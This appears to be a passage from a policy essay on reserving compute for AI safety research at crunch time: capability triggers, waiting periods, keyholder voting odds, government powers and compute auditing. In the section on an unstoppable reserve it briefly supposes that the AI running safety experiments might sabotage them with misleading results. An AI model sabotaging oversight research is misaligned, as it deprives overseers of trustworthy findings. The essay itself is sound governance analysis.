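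ptd admits that this is heavily simplified. A bigger problem for a reserve is that 205 comes very late. The AI Futures Project's model puts AI that outperforms top human experts at about 210. If the index rises by 15 points a year, which is only an assumption, AI would get from 205 to 210 in four months. Gan's 18-month takeoff ends at about the same level of ability, and at that pace it would begin near 188. A reserve that opened at 205 would miss the first year, when safety research does the most good in Gan's model.

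The delay is longer if the condition uses public scores. At the same pace, a lab that keeps each new model to itself for six months will have internal models 7.5 points ahead of its public ones. By the time a public model scored 205, the lab would have an internal model above 212. Cotra would like companies to report their highest internal scores every three months, whether or not they have released anything.

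The index itself can also change. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) reports that the revised index depends on how Epoch treats perfect scores, which become more common as models improve. Cotra expects today's tests to reach their ceilings well before AI could take over the world. A contract should therefore specify the version of the index and who picks a replacement. Lifland and colleagues suggest including some private benchmarks, which would make it harder for a company to train its models for the test. A lab that wanted to keep a reserve closed would have an incentive to make its models look weaker, so someone outside the lab should run the tests.

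ptd defends the proposal as a precedent that companies might accept. That seems reasonable for a standing safety share, which a lab can raise later. For a reserve that lasts six months, a trigger somewhere in the 180s would be better.

### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes requiring developers to wait after they finish training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to set this wait at 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, during which safety and security researchers can use the model. The delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

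A waiting period after each new model gives safety researchers a head start with it. With 10,000 GPUs, they would have 14.4 million GPU-hours in 60 days, or 3.4 million in 14. But the wait restricts only the new model, so a lab could keep using its chips for capability research with the old one. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate the resulting delay to superintelligence. In that model, a 60-day wait after each new model adds 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait adds 37. Amodei had hoped that slowing down would give an extra year or two.

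In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Häggström optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude will follow once AI starts to improve itself, so the 14-day waits would total 12 weeks.

If the wait starts for a model that isn't much stronger, little is lost. It could start too late if a lab lets a half-trained model help with research before training officially ends. And it might never start if a lab improves its models in small steps. If "significantly more capable" meant five points on Epoch's index, six upgrades of four points each would take a lab from 181 to 205 without any wait. Comparing each model with the last one that went through a wait would prevent this. Lifland and colleagues don't need to define "significantly", because they would let companies do AI research only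 with models that finished training some fixed time earlier, perhaps nine months.

A reserve could open on the same event without waiting for a law. Each time a developer finished a new frontier model, part of the reserve would open for 60 days, giving safety researchers chips as well as a head start. The rest would be saved for the next model.

### Why funders would hesitate

If people decide when to release the reserve, no one has to define crunch time in advance. But this brings back Wiblin's worry, which Cotra shared, that a funder's leaders would dither over spending billions.

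Suppose that opening the reserve does three units of good if crunch time has begun and wastes one unit if it hasn't. The funder should open it once the probability that crunch time has begun passes 25%. A director who minds a false alarm three times as much as the waste justifies will wait until the probability reaches 50%. If new evidence raises the probability by five percentage points a month, the director will open the reserve five months later than the funder should, a delay almost as long as a six-month crunch time.

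Cotra thinks the decision would be easier if AI had already taken over much of the funder's work, because the funder's staff would have seen for themselves what AI can do. If AI were still unreliable at judging grants, the staff would not feel that the moment had come. She suggests that funders prepare by tracking how much of their spending goes on AI labor and asking whether it is rising as fast as AI improves.

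A funder can also make release the default when nobody decides. For example, the reserve could open 14 days after an agreed measure passes its threshold unless the keyholders vote to keep it closed. Opening a tenth of the reserve first would also help, because a false alarm would then release $1 billion rather than $10 billion.

### Two keys out of three

Suppose there are three keyholders. If crunch time has begun, each wrongly refuses to open the reserve with probability 0.2. If it hasn't, each wrongly agrees with probability 0.1. For now, assume their mistakes are independent.

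If two of the three must agree, the reserve stays shut when at least two refuse, which has a probability of 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%. The probability of a wrongful release is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

| Keys required | Failure to release | Wrongful release |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three | 48.8% | 0.1% |

A single keyholder would fail to release the reserve at crunch time 20% of the time and would release it wrongly 10% of the time. Requiring two of three keys is better on both counts. Requiring all three protects the reserve very well against wrongful release, but fails to release it at crunch time in almost half of cases.

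The one-key rule may be the best for a single vote, although it looks reckless. If there is an even chance that crunch time has begun, the one-key rule does less expected harm than requiring two of three keys whenever missing crunch time is more than about 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Many people who want a reserve would put that ratio far higher.

Repeated votes weaken the case for letting any one keyholder release the reserve. If the keyholders vote every quarter for three years before crunch time, and their mistakes are independent each time, the one-key rule has a 98% chance of opening the reserve too early. Requiring two of the three keys lowers the chance to 29%, and requiring all three lowers it to about 1%. Real keyholders would probably repeat their earlier judgments, which would make these figures too high, but voting less often would still help. The keyholders could vote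 only after a capability score or automation measure passed its threshold, so they wouldn't have to turn down a release every few months.

### When the keyholders are under the same pressure

Keyholders are unlikely to make mistakes independently. They would read the same reports and might depend on the same lab for information, and a government could pressure all of them at once. They might even ask the same AI model whether crunch time had begun, and one flaw in it could then mislead all three.

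Suppose that 10% of the time something makes all three refuse when they should agree, and 5% of the time something makes all three agree when they should refuse. Otherwise they err independently, at rates that keep each one's overall error rates the same as before.

| Keys required | Failure to release | Wrongful release |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 10.1% | 19.2% |
| Two of three | 13.1% | 5.8% |
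| All three | 36.8% | 5.0% |

Shared pressure most increases the kind of error each rule was best at preventing. The one-key rule now fails to release about 13 times as often as before, and the three-key rule releases wrongly 50 times as often. If the three keyholders always acted together, every rule would perform exactly as well as a single keyholder.

Who holds the keys therefore matters as much as how many keyholders there are. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting Amodei set the pace of AI when Anthropic is winning the race. The same objection applies to giving a lab's chief executive a key. Amodei's own proposal includes outside evaluators, modeled on bank supervisors, who would work inside the labs with employee-like access. An evaluator with a key would be well placed to notice crunch time early, but the lab controls that access, so the other keys should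 go to people who don't rely on it. For example, a safety organization in another country and a retired judge would face few of the same pressures as the evaluator or each other.

Cotra doubts that a small group with formal authority could sound the alarm by itself. She expects it to take a broad public discussion, as it did when Joe Biden left the 2024 presidential race after weeks of argument about his debate performance. Three keyholders have an easier task because they only have to open a reserve, not persuade a country. But they would find it easier to act if the evidence were public.

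### Management and acquirers

Even when an independent trust owns the chips, a lab's managers can keep a reserve from being used by withholding evidence that crunch time has started. The lab produces most of that evidence and has reasons to hold some of it back. Cotra pointed out that a company would attract imitators if it seemed to be discovering things too fast and would worry its investors if it seemed too slow. The agreement could require the lab to report certain figures on fixed dates and treat a missing report as though the threshold had been passed, so that withholding a report would bring the release forward.

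Managers also control a lab's staff. Parekh reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving over 100 more. This shows how quickly a lab can redirect skilled workers when its leaders want to. The same leaders could move them back in a week, leaving a trust that had relied on them with chips but nobody to run the experiments.

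An acquirer could undo a reserve without breaching any obligation. If it buys the whole company, the company's contracts normally remain in force, but an internal priority queue or an unwritten policy lasts only as long as the new owner wants it to. If it buys only selected assets, it can usually leave unwanted obligations behind. It may not need to buy anything the reserve's terms cover. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI startup Inflection and licensed its models, but did not acquire the company. After a deal like that, a safety trust might still have a valid claim on the company's best model, even though the company had stopped training models.

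The agreement should cover the departure of most of the research staff as well as a formal sale of the lab. In either case, it could require the lab to pay everything it still owes the reserve before the deal closes, and require the buyer to take on the promise of model access. The buyer would then pay less for the company, so the lab's current shareholders have a reason to resist such a clause.

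### The cloud provider

The provider that houses the chips can cut off access to them whatever the keyholders decide. It might want the capacity, or it might have a legitimate concern about how the chips are being used. Safety researchers write attack code, try to make models misbehave and test whether an AI can escape from its environment. Much of this could break the provider's usual rules on acceptable use, and an automated security system might suspend the account mid-experiment.

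The trust should get the provider's written permission in advance for the listed kinds of research, and a promise that the provider will suspend only the job that causes a problem. It could also divide the reserve between two providers. If each has an independent 10% chance of cutting off its half, the chance of losing everything falls from 10% to 1%. But the chance of losing at least half rises to 19%, so dividing the reserve makes sense only if the researchers can do useful work with half the chips. The two risks would not be independent if a government gave both providers the same order.

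### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the president direct private industry for national defense. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains its main powers. The government can require a company to accept a contract or to fill certain orders before all its others. It can also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as the president thinks necessary. Federal agencies routinely use the power to prioritize orders, including for software. Presidents used the allocation power to ration metals such as aluminum and copper during the Korean War, but have barely used it since.

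The government could empty a reserve with the priority power alone. Suppose a safety trust has 10,000 GPUs under contract, and the Defense Department places a priority order with the same provider for more GPUs than it has free. The provider has to fill that order first. By default, a company can reject a priority order for a service it doesn't supply, but cloud providers do rent out GPUs. The Act also generally protects a company from damages when it breaks other contracts to comply, so the trust probably couldn't collect on a clause that made the provider pay the market price of any missing GPU-hours.

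President Biden used the Act's information-gathering powers in an executive order, since rescinded, that made AI companies report on their training runs and safety tests. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that if it didn't allow the military unrestricted use of Claude by that Friday, the Pentagon would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Act. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) describes this as a threat to use the software even if Anthropic didn't agree. The government doesn't seem to have invoked the Act against Anthropic.

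Rozenshtein thinks the government would have had a plausible case for demanding Claude on different terms but a weaker one for making Anthropic retrain it, because retraining would look more like ordering a new product. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*, two Democratic senators objected that Congress had passed the law to mobilize resources in emergencies. But even a legally doubtful threat can work, because a company may give in before a court rules. Keyholders may give in too, and the government would not need to seize the reserve if it could persuade two of them to refuse.

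The Defense Production Act's powers were due to expire at the end of September 2026 unless Congress extended them. *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that the administration was still directing money under the Act in late October, but that doesn't prove that Congress renewed the powers to compel companies. Congress has extended the Act many times before, so plans for a reserve meant to last for years should account for these powers even if they have lapsed. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) criticizes administrations of both parties for stretching the Act's definition of national defense. That breadth could also help safety research, because a president who considered loss of control over AI a threat to the country could place a priority order for GPUs and give them to safety researchers.

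### Emergency powers and compensation

A president has limited power to seize property without a law that allows it. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from taking over the country's steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorized it. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block dealings in property during a declared emergency, but only if a foreign country or its nationals have an interest in the property. A reserve with a foreign trustee or donor is therefore more exposed to that law than an entirely American one, which is a drawback of putting one of the keys abroad.

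Under US export controls, giving controlled technology to a foreign researcher inside the United States can count as an export, so a new rule could bar part of a safety team from its own project. The rules can also change quickly. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, reports that the Commerce Department acted in November 2026 through an interim final rule, which usually takes effect before the public has commented on it.

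If the government takes private property for public use, the Constitution requires it to pay just compensation, normally the market value. At a market price of $5 per GPU-hour, a trust that had 10,000 of its own GPUs taken for six months could claim $219 million. But the trust might have to sue, and crunch time would probably be over before it won.

A trust that only had a contract for the GPUs might get no compensation if the government seized them. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had the right to buy steel below the market price when the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract without taking it, so it owed the buyer nothing. By that reasoning, a trust with a contract at $2.50 could lose $109.5 million in value and have no claim. This is a reason for a safety reserve to own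 some of its chips.

### Keeping the chips and losing the model

A government can also make a reserve much less useful without seizing the chips, by restricting the models that researchers would run on them. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

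An outside safety group that relied on those models would have lost access to its best AI for 19 days, about a tenth of a six-month crunch time, but kept all its GPUs. With 10,000 GPUs, it would have had 4.6 million GPU-hours in that time to use on weaker models or on experiments that needed no AI assistant. It would have had no obvious claim for compensation, since the government had taken none of the group's property.

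The order lasted less than three weeks, at a time when a few weeks could not decide the outcome. At crunch time a government would have stronger reasons to restrict the best models, some of them good, such as keeping the models away from hackers. The keyholders can't overrule an order like that. But a reserve can keep permission to use a second developer's models, keep a tested open-weight model on its own chips, and ask governments in advance to exempt safety research. Amodei's 14-day wait is a precedent for such an exemption because it leaves safety researchers free to use the new model.

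### A reserve that nobody can override

One objection to making a reserve too secure is that its purpose might turn out to be mistaken. People who write its terms in 2026 have to guess what will matter at crunch time. Cotra expects AI to create several urgent problems besides misalignment, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Thousands of GPUs might be running alignment experiments while hospitals need help fixing their software. It would be worse if the AI doing the safety research turned out to be sabotaging it, because a reserve that nobody could stop would keep running thousands of agents that produce misleading results.

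Gan's finding that an early commitment usually has little downside is only a partial answer, because it assumes the research at least addresses the right danger. The reserves in these examples would also be small next to a leading lab's compute, so using one badly for six months would be wasteful but hardly catastrophic. Reserving a quarter of a leading lab's compute would be much harder to justify without some way to change course.

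The power to pause a reserve can be separate from the power to take it back. One keyholder could be allowed to freeze the research for 30 days if there were signs of sabotage. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, mistakenly freezing 10,000 GPUs for that long would waste $18 million. Moving the compute to another protective purpose, such as fixing software or developing vaccines, could require the consent of all the keyholders and a published explanation. The compute could not be returned to the lab for capability research, even if the lab successfully argued that the reserve's purpose was mistaken.

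## Checking that the reserve exists and adds to safety work

A developer could hold a real reserve, release it on time, use it only for safety research, and still do little more safety research than before. To rule this out, an outsider must answer four questions, each of which requires a different kind of evidence.

| Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the capacity exist? | The provider's delivery records, or a visit to the chips |
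| Is it free of other claims? | A full list of the lenders, tenants and customers with rights over the chips |
| Did safety researchers use it? | Records of the jobs that ran on it |
| Did total safety compute rise? | The lab's safety compute outside the reserve, before and after the release |

### Capacity that exists and is free

A lab that has signed a contract for compute may not have that compute yet. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) explain in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that Anthropic usually contracts for compute 12 to 18 months ahead, and that it did not disclose in its filing how much of that capacity had arrived or was in use. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts the company's chip contracts at $800 billion, about 90 times its compute bill for the first half of 2026. Nearly all of that compute has yet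 to be delivered, so a reserve made of such contracts might be genuine and still contain no working chips.

An auditor can check delivery by counting GPU-hours. A reserve of 10,000 GPUs should supply 7.3 million GPU-hours in an average month. If the provider's records show 6.2 million, about 1,500 of the chips are missing or out of service. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that American securities rules already require oil and gas producers to report their output using common definitions, and they want similar rules for AI developers. A common definition of a delivered GPU-hour would also make reserves easier to compare.

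A lab may have already promised its reserved chips to others, and some of those promises are hard to find. American lenders usually register their claims on a borrower's equipment in public records, but a promise to a customer may appear only in a private contract. Suppose a lab with 100,000 GPUs has guaranteed 70,000 to customers, leased 25,000 to another company and reserved 10,000 for safety. Each promise looks credible by itself, but together they come to 105,000. If the lab meets its other promises first, only 5,000 GPUs are left for safety. An auditor therefore has to add up the claims on all the lab's chips, unless the reserve is a separate cluster that nobody else has a right to use. Such shortages are plausible, since Anthropic says that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply.

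### Why a reserve of 10 may add only 4

Suppose a lab uses 6 units of compute for safety research in an ordinary quarter. At crunch time it releases a reserve of 10 units, and safety researchers use all of it. The increase in safety research depends on what the lab does with the original 6.

| Ordinary safety budget after the release | Reserve used | Total safety compute | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
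| 6 (unchanged) | 10 | 16 | 10 |
| 3 (halved) | 10 | 13 | 7 |
| 0 (cut entirely) | 10 | 10 | 4 |

If *O* is the ordinary budget before the release, *O*′ the ordinary budget afterwards and *R* the reserve, the increase is *R* − (*O* − *O*′). In the worst case, the ordinary budget falls to zero and the increase is *R* − *O*, so a reserve smaller than *O* might add nothing. Auditing the reserve alone would not reveal this, because safety researchers used the full 10 units in all three rows.

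A lab can make this switch easily because most of its chips can do most kinds of work. In the filing Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Nobody has to touch the reserved chips or act in bad faith. A manager planning next quarter's budget might notice that the safety teams have plenty of compute and give their usual allocation to a team that is short. Putting the reserve in an outside trust doesn't prevent this, because the lab still sets its own safety budget.

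The remedy is to set a minimum for ordinary safety compute that the lab must meet without counting the reserve. In the example, a minimum of 6 units guarantees that the reserve adds all 10 units. A minimum of 4 guarantees that it adds at least 8, because the lab could cut ordinary safety compute by only 2.

The floor on safety compute should be a share of the lab's total compute, because labs grow. For example, a lab might use 6 of its 100 units of compute for safety now, and have 200 units when it releases a reserve of 10. At a constant share, it would then be using 12 units for safety without the reserve. If it instead uses 6 plus the reserve, its total is 16, so the reserve has added only 4 units, even though safety compute has risen by 10. Nobody can observe what a lab would have done without a reserve, so the agreement has to choose a stand-in. The lab's average safety share over the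 year before it agreed to the reserve seems reasonable.

Lifland and colleagues propose a legal minimum for safety compute, starting at around 5%, which is low enough to do little harm if all of it effectively went to capability research. They would raise the minimum to something like 25% once the compute was producing safety progress without too much capability progress. A minimum like that would serve as the floor for ordinary safety work, provided the reserve didn't count toward it. Otherwise, a lab at exactly 25% could release a reserve worth 10% of its compute, cut ordinary safety work to 15% and still comply.

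A floor has drawbacks. A lab might have good reasons to spend less on safety for a while, such as when a large experiment has just finished, though averaging the share over several quarters would allow for that. A lab that expects a floor based on its past spending also has some reason to keep that spending low. I still expect a voluntary reserve without a floor to add much less to safety work than its size suggests, at least at a lab under competitive pressure.

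### How an auditor could follow the compute

A floor requires someone to check all of a lab's compute. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes regular reports on how each company divides its compute, verified by independent auditors. The auditors would check that the compute they can see is divided as the company reports, and that the company isn't using other compute they can't see.

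Under a procedure that Dean and Larsen worked out in November 2026, a company would first log every job on its chips. For research jobs, the log would record the owner, type of chip, time, code and datasets, and any further jobs or AI agents that the job started. For a reserve, the log would need one more entry showing whether a job ran on reserved or ordinary compute. An auditor could then check both the reserve and the floor from the same records.

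The company would then convert the logged hours to a common unit such as H100-hours, and the conversion ratio it picks affects the safety share. Suppose safety research gets 3,000 hours on H100s, and capability research gets 3,000 hours on a newer chip. Safety research has a quarter of the compute if the newer chip counts as three times as fast, but a third if it counts as twice as fast. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their ratios so that outsiders can redo this calculation.

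Next, AI classifiers and people would sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. Any job that improves capabilities at all would count as capability research, even if it also improves safety. The company would separately estimate how much of its compute was idle, including spare machines and new racks not yet in use. Without this estimate, unused reserved chips would look like ordinary downtime.

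The line between safety and capability research is disputed because the same work often advances both. If researchers find out why a model ignores instructions, the fix may make it both safer and a better product. How much a result helps capabilities may also depend on what other people later do with it. The lab knows the most about this, but it benefits from a broad definition of safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026) write in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* that the boundary is too fuzzy for any definition to track an activity's true effect. They would rather count harmless work as capability research than let real capability research pass as something else. This suits a limit on capability research, but under a safety floor, a lab would get no credit for some useful safety work. Lifland and colleagues would mostly avoid classifying research by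 making companies publish it.

Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the results every two weeks, which would give outsiders about 13 reports during a six-month crunch. Each report would describe the method, the likely error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from outside capability research, picked at random in proportion to the compute they used.

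An auditor who examines a sample of 30 projects and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident that less than about 9.5% of the compute in this category is misclassified. If a tenth of it were really capability research, the chance of drawing 30 genuine projects in a row would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The auditor's confidence assumes an ability to recognize capability research, which may require access to the code as well as a description.

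To give the reports legal weight, Dean and Larsen would first put them in the safety frameworks that a California law, SB 53, requires of large developers. Later they would move the reports to financial disclosures or some other channel where a false figure carries real liability. They expect a chief executive and board who had to vouch for the numbers would do a lot of checking themselves.

So far this is a proposal, and Dean and Larsen say they are not very confident in any given detail. Auditors would have to rely mainly on records, interviews and access to the lab's systems. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, reviewed the technical alternatives in *Recent work on AI workload verification* and concluded that they aren't ready to deploy. Cloud providers offer some independent confirmation because they can tell whether a job is training a model or running one, but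 would find it much harder to tell whether the job is about safety.

### What an error of 6% could hide

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic procedure would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even with companies under strong pressure to misreport. This figure is an estimate, not the result of a trial audit. In their one-line statement of it, they do not specify what the 6% is a percentage of, and that choice matters a great deal for safety research.

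The 6% most naturally means the share of the company's total compute that could be going to capability research while the company reports it as something else. It could also be a percentage of the figure the company reports. The table shows the range of true safety shares under each reading.

| Reported safety share of all compute | If the error is 6 points of all compute | If the error is 6% of the reported figure |
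|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0% to 12% | 5.6% to 6.4% |
| 15% | 9% to 21% | 14.1% to 15.9% |
| 25% | 19% to 31% | 23.5% to 26.5% |

An error of 6 percentage points is tolerable for the plan's main purpose. In Dean and Larsen's example, capability research falls from 64% of compute to 19%, and an auditor who was wrong by 6 points would still see a large drop. But a 6% safety share is no larger than that error, so an auditor with only the published totals couldn't rule out that the lab was doing no safety research. Anthropic's 6% was a share of research compute, so it was an even smaller share of total compute. If the auditor can't confirm the floor of 6 in the earlier example, the increase that the reserve guarantees drops back to 4.

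Auditors can do better by looking at the safety jobs themselves. To enforce a minimum amount of safety research, they only have to find enough of it, whereas enforcing a limit on capability research requires showing that none is going on elsewhere.

Suppose a lab reports 100 units of compute, 6 of them for safety, and an auditor finds that 30 randomly chosen safety projects are all genuine. The auditor can be 95% confident that at least 5.4 of the 6 units go to real safety research. If the lab also has 6 units that the auditor doesn't know about, the safety share is still at least 5.4/106, or 5.1%, with the same confidence. The undisclosed compute therefore lowers the safety share by less than one percentage point.

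A reserve on separate chips is easier to check than the floor. The auditor can compare the reserve's job records with the provider's count of GPU-hours, and activity elsewhere in the lab doesn't affect the result. A lab that wants credit for a small reserve therefore has a reason to keep it physically separate, though this makes the chips less convenient to use.

### Outside evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a plan to embed independent evaluators from several organizations in the company. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements such as how compute is divided, with access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. With that access, they could probably answer all four questions about a reserve inside the lab, including whether the lab's ordinary safety budget fell after the release.

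It is unclear whether any of the evaluators have started work. Amodei has proposed requiring such evaluators by law, but that doesn't show how far Anthropic has carried out its own plan. METR's investigation of Anthropic is related, but a single investigation can't replace evaluators who check every few weeks how compute is divided. Until Anthropic names the organizations and they confirm what they can see, outsiders should treat its safety share as self-reported.

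Evaluators also need their own money and AI. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a METR inquiry into a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The inquiry used about $400,000 worth of tokens, the small units of text in which developers bill for AI use, and OpenAI paid for them. An auditor who uses AI to sort a lab's job records could face a similar bill. A safety trust could easily afford this, since the one in the earlier example had about $26 million for running costs and the audit would use less than 2% of it.

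Stan also reports that California has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so a reserve that waited for certified auditors might have none when crunch time began. The reserve's founders could instead name an auditor in the agreement, have the trust pay the fees, and let the keyholders choose any replacement.
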